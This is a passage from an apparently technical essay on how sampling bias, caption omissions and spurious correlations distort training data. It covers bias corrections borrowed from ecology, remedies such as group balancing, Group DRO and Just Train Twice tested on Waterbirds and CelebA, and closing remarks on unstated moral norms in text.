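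For each species, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted whether a record was a sighting or a collar location, using only conditions likely to affect observers, such as roads, settlements, busy paths and forest. This *observer model* estimates how volunteers' sightings differ from the places animals use. For example, sightings of all three species were less likely than collar locations to be in forest, presumably because trees hide animals.

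They then used the observer model to choose background points with the same bias as the sightings, much as a target group does. For moose, the correlation between the sightings map and the collar map rose from −0.42 to 0.47. For reindeer it rose from 0.57 to 0.95, but for roe deer it was already 0.65 and didn't improve. The estimated effects of altitude and farmland did not move closer to those from the collars, and some moved further away. The researchers tested the corrected maps against the same collar data they had used to build the observer model, so the improvements may look larger than they would with new animals.

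The same idea would work for text. A researcher could train a classifier to distinguish documents in a web crawl from those in a small designed sample, then examine which features it relied on. If the classifier failed, the two collections might be alike, or they might differ in a way its features didn't capture.

Collars are too expensive to put on every species. In *Bias correction in species distribution models* (2015), Fithian, Elith and colleagues fitted one model to planned surveys and casual records of many species. They assumed that the bias in the casual records varies from place to place in the same way for all species. This let them estimate the bias from well-surveyed species and apply that estimate to a species with no survey data.

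A test of this method covered 36 species of eucalypt in south-eastern Australia, where casual records were strongly biased towards the coast and Sydney. Pooling the data substantially improved predictions for species with few survey records. The method assumes that the bias is the same for every species, which would fail for the reindeer and moose in Norway, since roads affected sightings of reindeer but hardly affected those of moose. For text, researchers could estimate the bias by checking a few attributes of people against reliable records, then apply that estimate to other attributes, but only if writers mention all of these attributes for similar reasons.

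### Auditing a model

These methods suggest auditing an image or language model by comparing the world, the training corpus and the model on one concept. For example, the audit could compare how often kitchens have dirty dishes in view.

To measure real kitchens, researchers would draw households at random and ask each to photograph its kitchen at a set time without tidying up. To measure the corpus, they would draw a random sample of training images whose captions mention a kitchen, and have people count dirty dishes by the same rules. To test the model, they could ask it what share of kitchens have dirty dishes, count the dirty dishes in kitchens it generates, and check whether it recognises a tidy kitchen more reliably than a messy one. They should try several wordings of each prompt, because five worked examples were enough to change PaLM's answers about colours.

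The invented figures below show why all three measurements are necessary.

| World | Corpus | Model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 10% | The model has copied people's habits |
| 60% | 10% | 2% | It has exaggerated them |
| 60% | 10% | 55% | It has mostly made up for them |
| 60% | 60% | 10% | The cause is in the training or the test |

Without the world sample, the model in the top row would seem accurate because it matches its data. Without the corpus sample, researchers would find the same error in the top and bottom rows and couldn't tell that only the top model needs different photographs.

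*ObjectNet* (2019), by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, was an early attempt to control how the objects in a dataset are photographed. Crowdworkers took 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of objects in their homes, following random instructions about the room, the camera angle and the object's orientation. Image classifiers of the time scored 40–45 percentage points lower on these than on ordinary web photographs. By 2022, the best models identified over 80% of the objects, so *ObjectNet* is now mainly of historical interest.

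*ObjectNet* also couldn't supply the world column of the table. Its random instructions made a chair lying on its side as common as an upright one, so it tested whether models relied on the usual view but gave no information about how often people see each view. *GeoDE* (2023), by Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, is a more recent collection of commissioned photographs, with 61,940 images of 40 kinds of objects from six regions of the world, but its contributors still chose which chair to photograph. The closest current equivalent to the world column is the surveyed ecological plots that Arens and colleagues used to test *SAGE*.

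### Costs and concepts without a measurable truth

A reference sample can be fairly small. Four hundred randomly chosen kitchens would give a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points. But equally precise estimates for each of 20 countries would take 8,000 kitchens, and something found in one kitchen in a thousand would probably not appear in a sample of 400.

People can also refuse to take part. If households with clean kitchens are more willing to send a photograph, the reference sample is distorted too, and Meng's formula applies to it as it does to web data. Even the Axios–Ipsos poll, the most accurate of the three American surveys, was off by 4.2 points. It therefore makes sense to spend money on persuading more of the chosen households to reply before adding new ones. Researchers could use the cheaper tests to decide which concepts to audit, but should also include some that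 showed no problem in those tests, since shared omissions are hard to detect.

Some concepts, such as rudeness, can't be measured apart from how people react. Researchers could show the same messages to a random sample of people and compare their judgments with a model's. This would reveal whether the model uses the word "rude" differently from that population, but somebody has to decide which population to sample. If half the people find a message rude and half don't, researchers have an accurate measure of the disagreement but no single correct answer for the model to match.

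## What do remedies for spurious features repair?

Suppose an audit finds that a model recognises kitchens partly by their tidiness. Collecting new photographs would be expensive, so machine-learning researchers have looked for ways to retrain a model on existing data. Most of these remedies give more weight to examples where the spurious feature would lead the model to the wrong answer, here the messy kitchens.

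### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the standard test case, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They placed birds from one set of photographs onto backgrounds from another, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. A network has to classify the bird in each picture as a waterbird or a landbird. A *group* is a subset of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. The last column of the table gives an ordinary network's accuracy on new pictures, as reported in *Just Train Twice* (2021), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues.

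| Group | Training images | Correct on new pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6 |

Ordinary training minimises the average error, and a rule based only on the background is right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so getting all of them wrong would barely change the average. A large network can also memorise the exceptions. One of Sagawa and colleagues' networks correctly classified every training image but only 60.0% of new images from the group it did worst on, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

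The background helps the model classify new pictures that follow the same pattern, but it can cause errors when a duck is in a field. Researchers therefore judge the remedies by *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, and usually accept a slightly lower average accuracy to improve it.

### Giving rare groups more weight

The simplest remedy is group balancing, which draws training examples from every group equally often. Each image of a waterbird on land then appears about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. This is inverse-probability weighting that uses group size as a proxy for the probability that an example was collected.

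Sagawa and colleagues developed a version of a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. It looks for the network that minimises

max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ)

where L₁ is the average loss in the first group, and so on. The training procedure gives each group a weight q, and all the weights start equal and add up to 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take an example and calculate the network's loss on it.
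2. Multiply the weight of the example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, making the adjustment larger if the group's weight is larger.

For example, suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. If η is 0.1, one update for each group changes the weights to 0.475 and 0.525. After 20 such rounds, they would be 0.12 and 0.88 if the losses stayed the same. In practice, the neglected group's loss falls during training, and its weight stops growing.

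Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on Waterbirds and two other datasets. In CelebA, the network has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Crowdworkers wrote many of the contradictions with words such as "never", so a network can use these words as a shortcut. This makes MultiNLI a real case of people's habits distorting a concept. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy:

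| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 / 97.0 | 47.8 / 94.9 | 66.4 / 82.8 |
| Group balancing | 88.0 / 95.1 | 83.3 / 92.9 | 64.8 / 81.2 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 77.7 / 81.4 |

Balancing achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but worsened results on MultiNLI, apparently because the network fitted the rarest group so closely that it did worse on the others. Fixed weights depend only on group size, while Group DRO adjusts its weights according to how hard each group is to learn.

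Both methods, like importance weights in general, can lose their effect if a large network memorises its training data. With standard settings, Group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group. A much stronger penalty on large parameters raised Group DRO's score to 86.7%. It lowered ordinary training's score to 37.8%, because a network that can't fit every example fails to fit the rare groups first.

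### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Balancing and Group DRO require somebody to record the background of every training image. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this work with Just Train Twice. They first train an ordinary network for a limited time, so that it learns the shortcut but hasn't yet memorised the exceptions. They then make many copies of each training example it gets wrong and train a second network on the enlarged dataset.

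The method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across four datasets, it closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO.

The first network's mistakes are only a rough guide to the rare groups. On Waterbirds, they included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the mistakes. By Liu and colleagues' figures, more than half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the right label. They suspect that the network missed these because waterbirds of any kind are fairly rare in the training data. Giving these images extra weight still helped, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% without it. When Liu and colleagues replaced every mistake with a random image from the same group, accuracy hardly changed. So the method seems to work mainly by changing the proportions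 of the groups, not by finding particularly instructive images.

The method also doesn't remove the need to know the groups. Liu and colleagues chose how long to train the first network and how many copies to make by measuring worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, which requires group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the method scored 62.5% on Waterbirds, worse than ordinary training. A small validation set can be enough. The method still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled images, but fell to 76.0% with half as many.

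### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features that earlier layers detect, such as webbed feet or waves, into a decision. An ordinary network may have learned to detect webbed feet but give them too little weight. In a method called deep feature reweighting, researchers keep the earlier layers fixed and train a new last layer on images from outside the training set, with equal numbers from every group. The method takes little computation and requires group labels only for those images.

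Retraining the last layer sometimes helped even when the second set appeared to be as unbalanced as the first. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that this was because of neural collapse, in which a network's features for all training images of a class become nearly identical. Most waterbirds in the training images are on water, so collapse would tie the class to that background, and retraining on images the network hadn't seen could undo this. But in their experiments, collapse didn't occur within the usual length of training.

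The balance of the groups explained the results better. Retraining helped a great deal when the groups in the second set were better balanced than in the first, but it didn't improve on ordinary training when the proportions were the same. Some methods improve the balance without using group labels. Taking equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds raises the share of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds data from 1.2% to 2.5%. Another method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), weights each image in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the first network assigned to the right label and γ sets the strength of the correction, and also adjusts for class size. Like Just Train Twice, AFR gives more weight to images that the first network did poorly on, many of which come from rare groups.

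### Discovering the groups

A model trained on web data, such as CLIP, may offer a better way to find the rare groups. CLIP represents each image as a list of numbers. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) remove the part of this representation that corresponds to the class names. A classifier trained on the remainder has to rely more on other things, such as the background, so the images it gets wrong are likely to have an unusual background. They then train a second classifier to predict the groups inferred from these errors, correct it for the groups' sizes, and add up its scores for the groups within each class.

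Of the images this procedure flagged in Waterbirds, 44.3% came from the worst group, compared with 24.1% for Just Train Twice. With a smaller version of CLIP, worst-group accuracy was 7.9% for an ordinary classifier, 61.7% for Just Train Twice and 84.3% for the new method. Knowing the true groups would have raised worst-group accuracy only to 86.8%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested CLIP without further training, checking whether an image matched a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" better than the alternative. A larger version of CLIP scored 26.5% on the worst group. Habits in web captions may partly explain this score, but so may the unusual word "landbird". On a test where cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, the same model scored 93.2% without further training. Training an ordinary classifier on the skewed photographs lowered this to 84.6%, so most of the shortcut there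 came from the small dataset rather than the web.

With text, a language model can suggest possible shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) asked one to write short programs that test for patterns, such as whether a sentence contains "never". They kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. A classifier may not use every such pattern, so they had a language model edit each pattern out of some sentences without changing the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's answer shifted. They then used the confirmed patterns to define the groups for retraining the last layer.

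BERT relied on 9 of 10 candidate patterns in MultiNLI, and RoBERTa on 6. Retraining raised accuracy on HANS, a test that exposes such shortcuts, by up to 12.58 points. On online comments labelled as toxic or not, the automatic groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, as good as hand-labelled groups. On a sentiment task, the procedure found no patterns that the classifier used, and retraining on the unused ones didn't help. However, BERT and RoBERTa are old and small, and large current models may use shortcuts that are harder to express as a simple test.

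### Looking for what stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation requires data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals or websites. It trains a network to find features for which the same final classifier works best in all of them. If 95% of waterbirds are on water in one environment and 70% in another, the best weight for the background differs, but the best weight for webbed feet should be the same. The network should therefore learn to use the feet and ignore the background.

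Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that ordinary training has sometimes done as well or better in independent benchmarks of this and similar remedies. Researchers also have to know the environments. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out that the search for stable features may fail if a method infers them wrongly. Even correct environments can't reveal a habit that they all share, such as not mentioning the colour of bananas.

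### What if a rare group has eight images?

Delzer and Bender tested several remedies under harsher conditions than the usual benchmarks. For most of their tasks they used only 800 training and 200 validation images, so the rarest groups had eight images for training and two for validation. The follicle task had more, with 93 training images in its rarest group. They trained small networks from scratch, then tried to correct them. The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies, and guessing would score 50%.

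| Task | Spurious feature | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Strength of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue | Colouring used by the hospital | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 78.7 |
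| Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 83.9 |

Last-layer retraining had little effect on most of the tasks, even though Delzer and Bender used the true groups for it. To keep the comparison equal, they retrained on reused training images instead of new ones. The networks usually classified those images perfectly already, so there was little left to correct.

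The last column is for a method that creates new images. A generator alters a picture just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher checks whether the feature the network is meant to detect has changed. If only the watermark has changed, the altered picture goes into the training data with its original label. This adds new examples to the rare groups instead of repeating the same eight. The method had some advantage in the comparison, because its teacher was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Bender also helped to develop the method.

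Finding the groups was difficult too. Delzer and Bender used a tool that clusters images according to which parts of them influenced the network. It worked almost perfectly for the squares, but only 20% of the images it assigned to one rare group in the smiling task belonged there. For blond hair, it sorted the photographs by background colour instead of gender. Two validation images in a rare group were also too few to choose a method's settings reliably.

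### Three conditions

The methods that reweight groups therefore need correct labels, data that includes the rare combinations, and somebody to name the groups or find a way to infer them.

If every duck in the data is on water, reweighting the data can't separate the duck from the water, just as it can't make up for ponds that nobody visits. Generated counterexamples might separate them, provided that the teacher recognises a duck on land. Naming the groups also gets harder as the number of spurious features grows. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that each added feature splits the data into smaller groups. With two classes and ten yes-or-no features there are 2,048 groups, so a dataset the size of Waterbirds would have about two images per group on average.

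The need for correct labels is the most serious obstacle when the labels come from captions, because every object that a writer leaves out becomes a false negative. Consider an invented set of 10,000 street photographs:

| What the photograph shows | Photographs | Captions that mention a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody riding a bicycle | 500 | 400 |
| A parked bicycle and no people | 500 | 50 |
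| People but no bicycle | 4,500 | 0 |
| Neither | 4,500 | 0 |

Suppose a network can distinguish these four kinds of photograph but can't predict which bicycles within each kind a writer will mention. After ordinary training, it would assign "bicycle" a probability of 80% when the bicycle is ridden and 10% when it is parked, so it would recognise the ridden bicycles and miss the parked ones.

Just Train Twice can't repair this. The first network's mistakes would be the 100 ridden bicycles that captions leave out and the 50 parked ones that they mention, so two-thirds of the examples that get extra weight would have a wrong label. The second network would recognise parked bicycles only if their 50 correct labels outweighed the 450 omissions, which takes more than nine copies of each mistake. But with more than four copies, the 100 omissions would outweigh the 400 correct labels for ridden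 bicycles, and the network would stop recognising them.

Balancing the groups by caption label and by the presence of people works better. The 50 photographs of parked bicycles whose captions mention the bicycle get the same total weight as the 4,950 photographs that have no people and no mention of a bicycle. Only 9% of the larger group show parked bicycles, so the network would give parked bicycles a 92% chance of being bicycles. It would recognise both kinds of bicycle, but its probabilities would no longer reflect how common bicycles are.

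This works because most photographs without the word "bicycle" in their captions have no bicycle in them. That isn't true of things people leave out because they are normal. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of yellow bananas, 20 of which have captions that say "yellow", and 50 photographs of green bananas. Of the photographs without the word "yellow", 95% show yellow bananas. After balancing, the network would give a yellow banana a 51% chance of being yellow.

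Captions can also make the evaluation misleading. If a network recognised all 500 parked bicycles, scoring it against the captions would count 450 of its answers as wrong, so a researcher who used captions to calculate worst-group accuracy might reject the best model.

### Correcting for wrong labels as well

In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much wrong labels harm these remedies. They flipped a share of the Waterbirds training labels at random and measured worst-group accuracy. KNN-RAD is an earlier method that corrects labels by comparing similar images, and POTER is their own method.

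| Labels flipped | Group DRO | AFR | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| 10% | 72.9 | 58.7 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 87.9 |
| 30% | 52.2 | 52.9 | 68.9 | 85.3 |

The sizes of the groups help explain the collapse of Group DRO. If 30% of the labels are wrong, about 1,049 landbirds on land are labeled "waterbird", but only about 39 waterbirds on land still are. The group labeled as waterbirds on land would then be 96% landbirds, and giving it more weight would train the network to classify landbirds on land as waterbirds.

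POTER requires a validation set in which people have checked the labels and recorded the groups. Jo and colleagues use it to build a reference collection that consists mostly of rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land. They then match the training images of each class to the reference images of that class so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, where the mismatch between two images depends on how much their features differ. This gives each training image a score, f, which is high if giving the image more weight would increase the total mismatch. The image's weight in training is proportional to exp(−f/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are.

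A waterbird on land closely resembles the reference images for its class and gets a high weight, while a landbird on land mislabeled as a waterbird doesn't and gets a low one. Both would count as hard examples in methods based on errors.

Random flips aren't quite like silence, though, because they also add false labels, while omissions only remove true ones. The closest test to silence used CelebA and mislabelled only blond men, as not blond. With 60% of these men mislabelled, worst-group accuracy was 84.8% for POTER and 63.7% for KNN-RAD. On Waterbirds, where both rare groups had wrong labels, the figures were 78.3% and 7.5%. KNN-RAD probably failed because most of the similar images it relied on were mislabelled too.

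POTER would probably help with the parked bicycles. It would give little weight to photographs whose captions omit the bicycle, because they would look unlike the checked photographs without bicycles, and the 50 whose captions mention one would count for more. But it doesn't correct the labels of the omitted bicycles, so the network would still have only those 50 examples to learn from. In the banana example, captions omit the colour 98% of the time, far above the 60% that Jo and colleagues tested.

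The method also needs examples of every rare combination in the validation set, and Jo and colleagues say that handling missing combinations remains an open problem. For captions, people have to look at some photographs of parked bicycles and yellow bananas and label what the caption writers left out. If they drew the photographs at random, the set would be a reference sample, and they could also use it to estimate how often captions omit bicycles, which POTER doesn't calculate.

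## Which method suits which distortion?

Of the three distortions, balancing groups suits only false association. Suppose a model learns the concept "dog" from captioned photographs of cities and villages, and its developers want it both to recognise dogs and to learn how common they are.

### Captions that leave out dogs

Suppose half of all scenes contain a dog, in cities and villages alike. Captions mention 20% of the dogs in city scenes, where there is plenty else to describe, and 80% of those in village scenes. With 1,000 photographs of each, we would expect these numbers:

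| | City | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a dog | 500 | 500 |
| One caption: mentions the dog | 100 | 400 |
| One caption: leaves out the dog | 400 | 100 |
| Three captions: none mentions a dog | 756 | 504 |
| Three captions: one does | 192 | 48 |
| Three captions: two do | 48 | 192 |
| Three captions: all do | 4 | 256 |

With one caption per photograph, dogs seem to be in 10% of city scenes and 40% of village scenes. Effort weighting leaves both figures unchanged because all photographs within each group get the same weight.

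Group balancing makes half the captions in each place mention a dog. This matches the true share only by coincidence, since balancing would still give 50% if dogs were in 30% of scenes. It also doesn't correct the labels, so 400 of the 900 city photographs labelled "no dog" (44%) still show one. But balancing does help with recognition, as it did with the parked bicycles. When a city photograph shows a dog, balancing would raise the probability that a network assigns to "dog" from 20% to 69%. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) also suggests that balancing should be somewhat resilient to wrong labels, though it considers random errors and not one-sided omissions.

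An occupancy model can recover the true share from three independent captions. The city captions contain 300 mentions of dogs. They also contain 60 pairs of captions that mention the same dog, one pair for each photograph with two mentions and three for each photograph with three. With three captions per photograph, the detection probability is the number of pairs divided by the number of mentions:

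city: p = 60 / 300 = 0.2, so ψ = 0.10 / 0.2 = 0.50

village: p = 960 / 1,200 = 0.8, so ψ = 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.50

The city estimate is much less precise, with a standard error of about 0.05 compared with 0.02 for the villages. It would also be too low if captions hardly ever mentioned some of the dogs, as with the yellow bananas. Fitting the model can be difficult too, because its equations can have several solutions, as Welsh and colleagues found.

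If each photograph has only one caption, a target group might help. Suppose cats are in 20% of scenes everywhere and captions omit them as often as they omit dogs. Captions would then mention cats in 4% of city scenes and 16% of village scenes, and would mention dogs 2.5 times as often as cats in both places. This suggests that dogs aren't rarer in cities, provided that cats aren't either. It doesn't show how common dogs are.

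### Too few photographs of villages

Now suppose captions mention every dog, but 80% of the photographs come from cities, even though city and village scenes are equally common in the world. Dogs are in 10% of city scenes and 50% of village scenes. Among 10,000 photographs, 800 of the 8,000 from cities and 1,000 of the 2,000 from villages show a dog, or 18% overall.

Effort weighting counts each city photograph as 0.625 and each village photograph as 2.5. The weighted count of photographs with dogs is then 500 from the city plus 2,500 from villages, or 30% of the total, which is the true share. Extra captions wouldn't help, because they would all agree. The occupancy model would correctly put the rate of omission at zero and leave the estimated share with dogs at 18%. Group balancing would change that share to 50%.

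If nobody photographed villages, dogs could be in none or all of the village scenes, or any share in between, so the share of all scenes with dogs could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. Boyd, Cooke and colleagues (2026) do the same calculation for a butterfly in *Why your DAG should probably incorporate sampling and measurement processes*. If observers visit 10% of map squares and find the butterfly in 60% of those, it could occupy between 6% and 96% of all squares. An assumption about the unvisited squares narrows the range, but if the assumption is wrong, the range can exclude the true answer.

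The developers could instead claim to know only how common dogs are in cities, where 10% is correct without weights. In *How to reduce sampling error in species population monitoring*, Boyd, Jarvis and colleagues (2026) list changing the target like this as an option, alongside collecting more data and using a different estimator. They consider it justified only when an accurate answer to a different question is better than an inaccurate answer to the original one.

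### Dogs on grass

Finally, suppose the captions are complete and the photographs are a fair sample of the world, but dogs usually stand on grass:

| | Dog | No dog |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 4,500 | 500 |
| Pavement | 500 | 4,500 |

A network that used only the ground to identify the animal would be right 90% of the time. Effort weighting changes nothing because every photograph already has the right weight, and an occupancy model would only confirm that half the scenes have a dog. Group balancing counts each photograph in the two small groups nine times as heavily as one in the large groups. By weight, half of the photographs with grass and half of those with pavement then contain a dog, so the ground no longer helps predict the animal.

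Balancing also removes some correct information. In this example, dogs really are more common on grass, and a model trained on balanced data would underestimate the chance of finding one on a lawn. Developers who want the model both to recognise dogs and to estimate how common they are may need to balance the data only for the first task.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models for *Change is Hard*, which compares 20 methods on 12 datasets. The methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy when the data had spurious features or rare classes. They helped little when some kinds of example were underrepresented, which is close to uneven coverage, and not at all when a kind was missing from the training data. Better worst-group accuracy also tended to come with lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of the model's predictions of at least one class were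 wrong. The models are old, but the pattern agrees with the example.

### Two distortions at once

Real data can have all three problems. Suppose there are too few village photographs, as before, and captions also mention only 20% of city dogs but 80% of village dogs. The true share of scenes with a dog is still 30%.

| Correction | Estimated share of scenes with a dog |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
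| Effort weighting | 21% |
| Occupancy model, fitted to each place separately | 18% |
| Both | 30% |

The order of the corrections matters if one removes information that the other needs. Developers who merged the weighted photographs and then fitted a single detection probability would get 28%. If they first thinned the data to one caption per photograph, they couldn't fit a reliable occupancy model.

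The order in which labels are corrected and groups are balanced can also determine whether balancing works. In the example of the photographs with grass and pavement, suppose captions mention 80% of the dogs on grass and 20% of those on pavement. If people correct the labels before the developers balance the groups, the ground no longer helps predict whether a photograph contains a dog. If the developers balance the groups by caption first, then correct the labels but keep the old weights, dogs will be in 82% of the weighted photographs with grass and 54% of those with pavement, so the network could still use grass as a shortcut.

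*Estimating uncertainty in observational studies of associations between continuous variables*, an epidemiological study of mercury exposure and children's test results, follows Sander Greenland's advice to correct biases in the reverse of the order in which they arose. Confounding exists in the population before the study begins, selection occurs when some people take part and others don't, and measurement errors occur when researchers measure the participants. The researchers therefore correct measurement errors first, then selection, then confounding. For captions, the same approach means correcting silence first, then coverage, then false association.

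When nobody knows the order, *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* recommends trying several orders or correcting for everything simultaneously. Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, tested simultaneous correction on simulated data about breastfeeding and asthma. In the simulation, breastfeeding multiplied the risk of asthma by 0.51, but an uncorrected analysis gave about 0.73. Correcting only for an unmeasured cause, only for errors in reported breastfeeding, or only for one kind of selection gave between 0.71 and 0.76. Correcting only for errors in reported asthma made breastfeeding seem harmful on average. Correcting for all of these together gave 0.50.

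The simultaneous method needs outside estimates of how strong each bias is, such as how often parents misreport asthma, and its result can only be as good as those estimates. When Wijesuriya and colleagues applied it to a real study of Australian children, the corrected result differed only slightly from the uncorrected one.

Ecologists can also combine effort weights with an occupancy model. Irvine, Rodhouse and colleagues (2018), in *Occupancy modeling species–environment relationships with non‐ignorable survey designs*, describe how to construct the weights and warn that ignoring how people chose the survey sites can lead to wrong conclusions. Analysts therefore need the survey design as well as the data. For web data, that would mean recording what the crawler fetched and what the filters rejected, and not merging separate captions.

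### Comparing the methods

| Method | Needs | Repairs | Leaves alone | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy model | Several independent descriptions of the same items | Silence that varies from one description to the next | Uneven coverage and false association | Underestimates what nearly everybody omits; copied text hides omissions |
| Target-group background | Records of similar things that people notice and mention for the same reasons | Uneven coverage, without a measure of effort | Omissions peculiar to one subject | Misleads where people seek out one member of the group |
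| Effort weighting | The chance of collecting each item, and a target population | Uneven coverage | Silence and false association | Can't fill empty regions; a few items may get enormous weights |
| Group balancing | Correct labels, known groups and examples of every combination | False association | Omitted labels | Can reinforce wrong labels; distorts estimates of how common things are |
| Reference sample | A small random sample and people to check it | Estimates of how common something is; can reveal all three distortions | The labels of everything outside the sample | Too small for rare things; people may refuse to take part |
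| New captions with explicit instructions | Money and a list of what to ask for | Silence about the things on the list | Everything not on the list, and uneven coverage | The list reflects its author's own sense of what matters |

### Is it better to collect new data?

Kamath and colleagues conclude from their work on captions that developers should collect data deliberately rather than rely on scale. They point out that when researchers faced an earlier version of the problem, in which people left obvious facts out of text, they built large collections of common knowledge. Bowler and colleagues likewise think that statistical methods are limited without better-coordinated data collection. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied sets of images consistently improved results for the group on which a model performs worst, though their comparison doesn't separate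 the effect of variety from that of size.

Replacing the data is expensive. Kamath and colleagues paid their caption writers $15 an hour. If each caption took a minute, writing one new caption for each of 2 billion web images would cost $500 million at that rate. A developer who later noticed another omission might have to pay for new captions again.

Measuring a distortion costs far less. The occupancy model in the example would need about 12,500 captions of 4,200 photographs to estimate the share of city scenes with a dog to within 5 percentage points. Asking people "Is there a dog?" about 400 randomly chosen photographs would be just as precise, without any assumptions about how people write captions. Doing this for 1,000 subjects in each of 20 countries would take 8 million answers, which would cost about $170,000 at five seconds per answer and the same hourly pay.

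If people can still look at the photographs, a direct question is better than an occupancy model. Occupancy models are more useful when nobody can go back and check, as with protests or facts about people's lives. The Indonesian plantation whose workers noted whatever wildlife they liked is also moving towards direct questions. van Strien and colleagues report that some observers now have a fixed list of species to record whenever they see them.

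An image model could answer the question about dogs even more cheaply, but it would be unreliable on anything that models tend to get wrong, such as the number of legs on a three-legged cat.

A small set of carefully checked examples can also help correct a large dataset. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses such a set to choose the weights of the other training examples. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels outside the checked set were wrong, and the paper recommends spending a limited budget on the quality of the checked set. The extra computation can be small. Jo and colleagues report that the main calculation for their weights took seconds even on their largest dataset.

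New data are essential where the old data contain no evidence, as when nobody photographs villages or every caption omits the same thing. The new data needn't be as thorough as the rest. Bowler and colleagues report that volunteers for the UK's Breeding Bird Survey can make fewer visits to remote upland sites, an allowance meant to get more of these sites visited. Fewer visits give less evidence about the birds that volunteers miss, so the better coverage comes with more uncertainty about detection.

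## Which values go unsaid in text?

A *norm* is a shared expectation about how people should behave. Writers rarely mention the norms that nearly everybody follows because they assume readers already know them, just as they rarely mention that a banana is yellow. For example, people complain about a man who pushed into a queue but don't write about the forty people who waited their turn. A language model that learns human values from text may therefore miss some of the values that people agree on most.

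The model could be wrong about how often people break a norm or about what the norm is. Suppose 10,000 guests visit friends' homes and 10 of them steal something. The hosts write about five of the thefts, and five other hosts mention that nothing went missing. Half of these accounts describe a theft, although only one guest in a thousand stole anything. A model that treated these accounts as representative would badly overestimate how often guests steal. But the hosts who wrote about thefts were presumably angry, so the model would still learn that guests shouldn't steal.

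People write more about a norm when they disagree about it, and least about norms that they neither break nor question. If people argue online about whether guests should bring wine, but never about whether guests may open the host's letters, there is plenty of text about the wine and hardly any about the letters.

### How much moral talk is there?

*The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023) used a phone app to record snippets of 542 Americans' days. Research assistants read all 50,961 transcripts and found moral content in 4.7% of them. A classifier found it in 2.2% of 111,886 private Facebook posts. Yet people in a separate survey estimated that about 21.5% of their conversations touched on morality, perhaps because such conversations are easy to remember.

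Atari and colleagues suggest that where people expect moral behaviour, they may talk only about violations and good deeds that require unusual sacrifice. Their figures are compatible with this but don't test it, because nobody counted how often the participants kept or broke a norm. The moral snippets also include affectionate remarks such as "I love you", so many of them aren't about violations.

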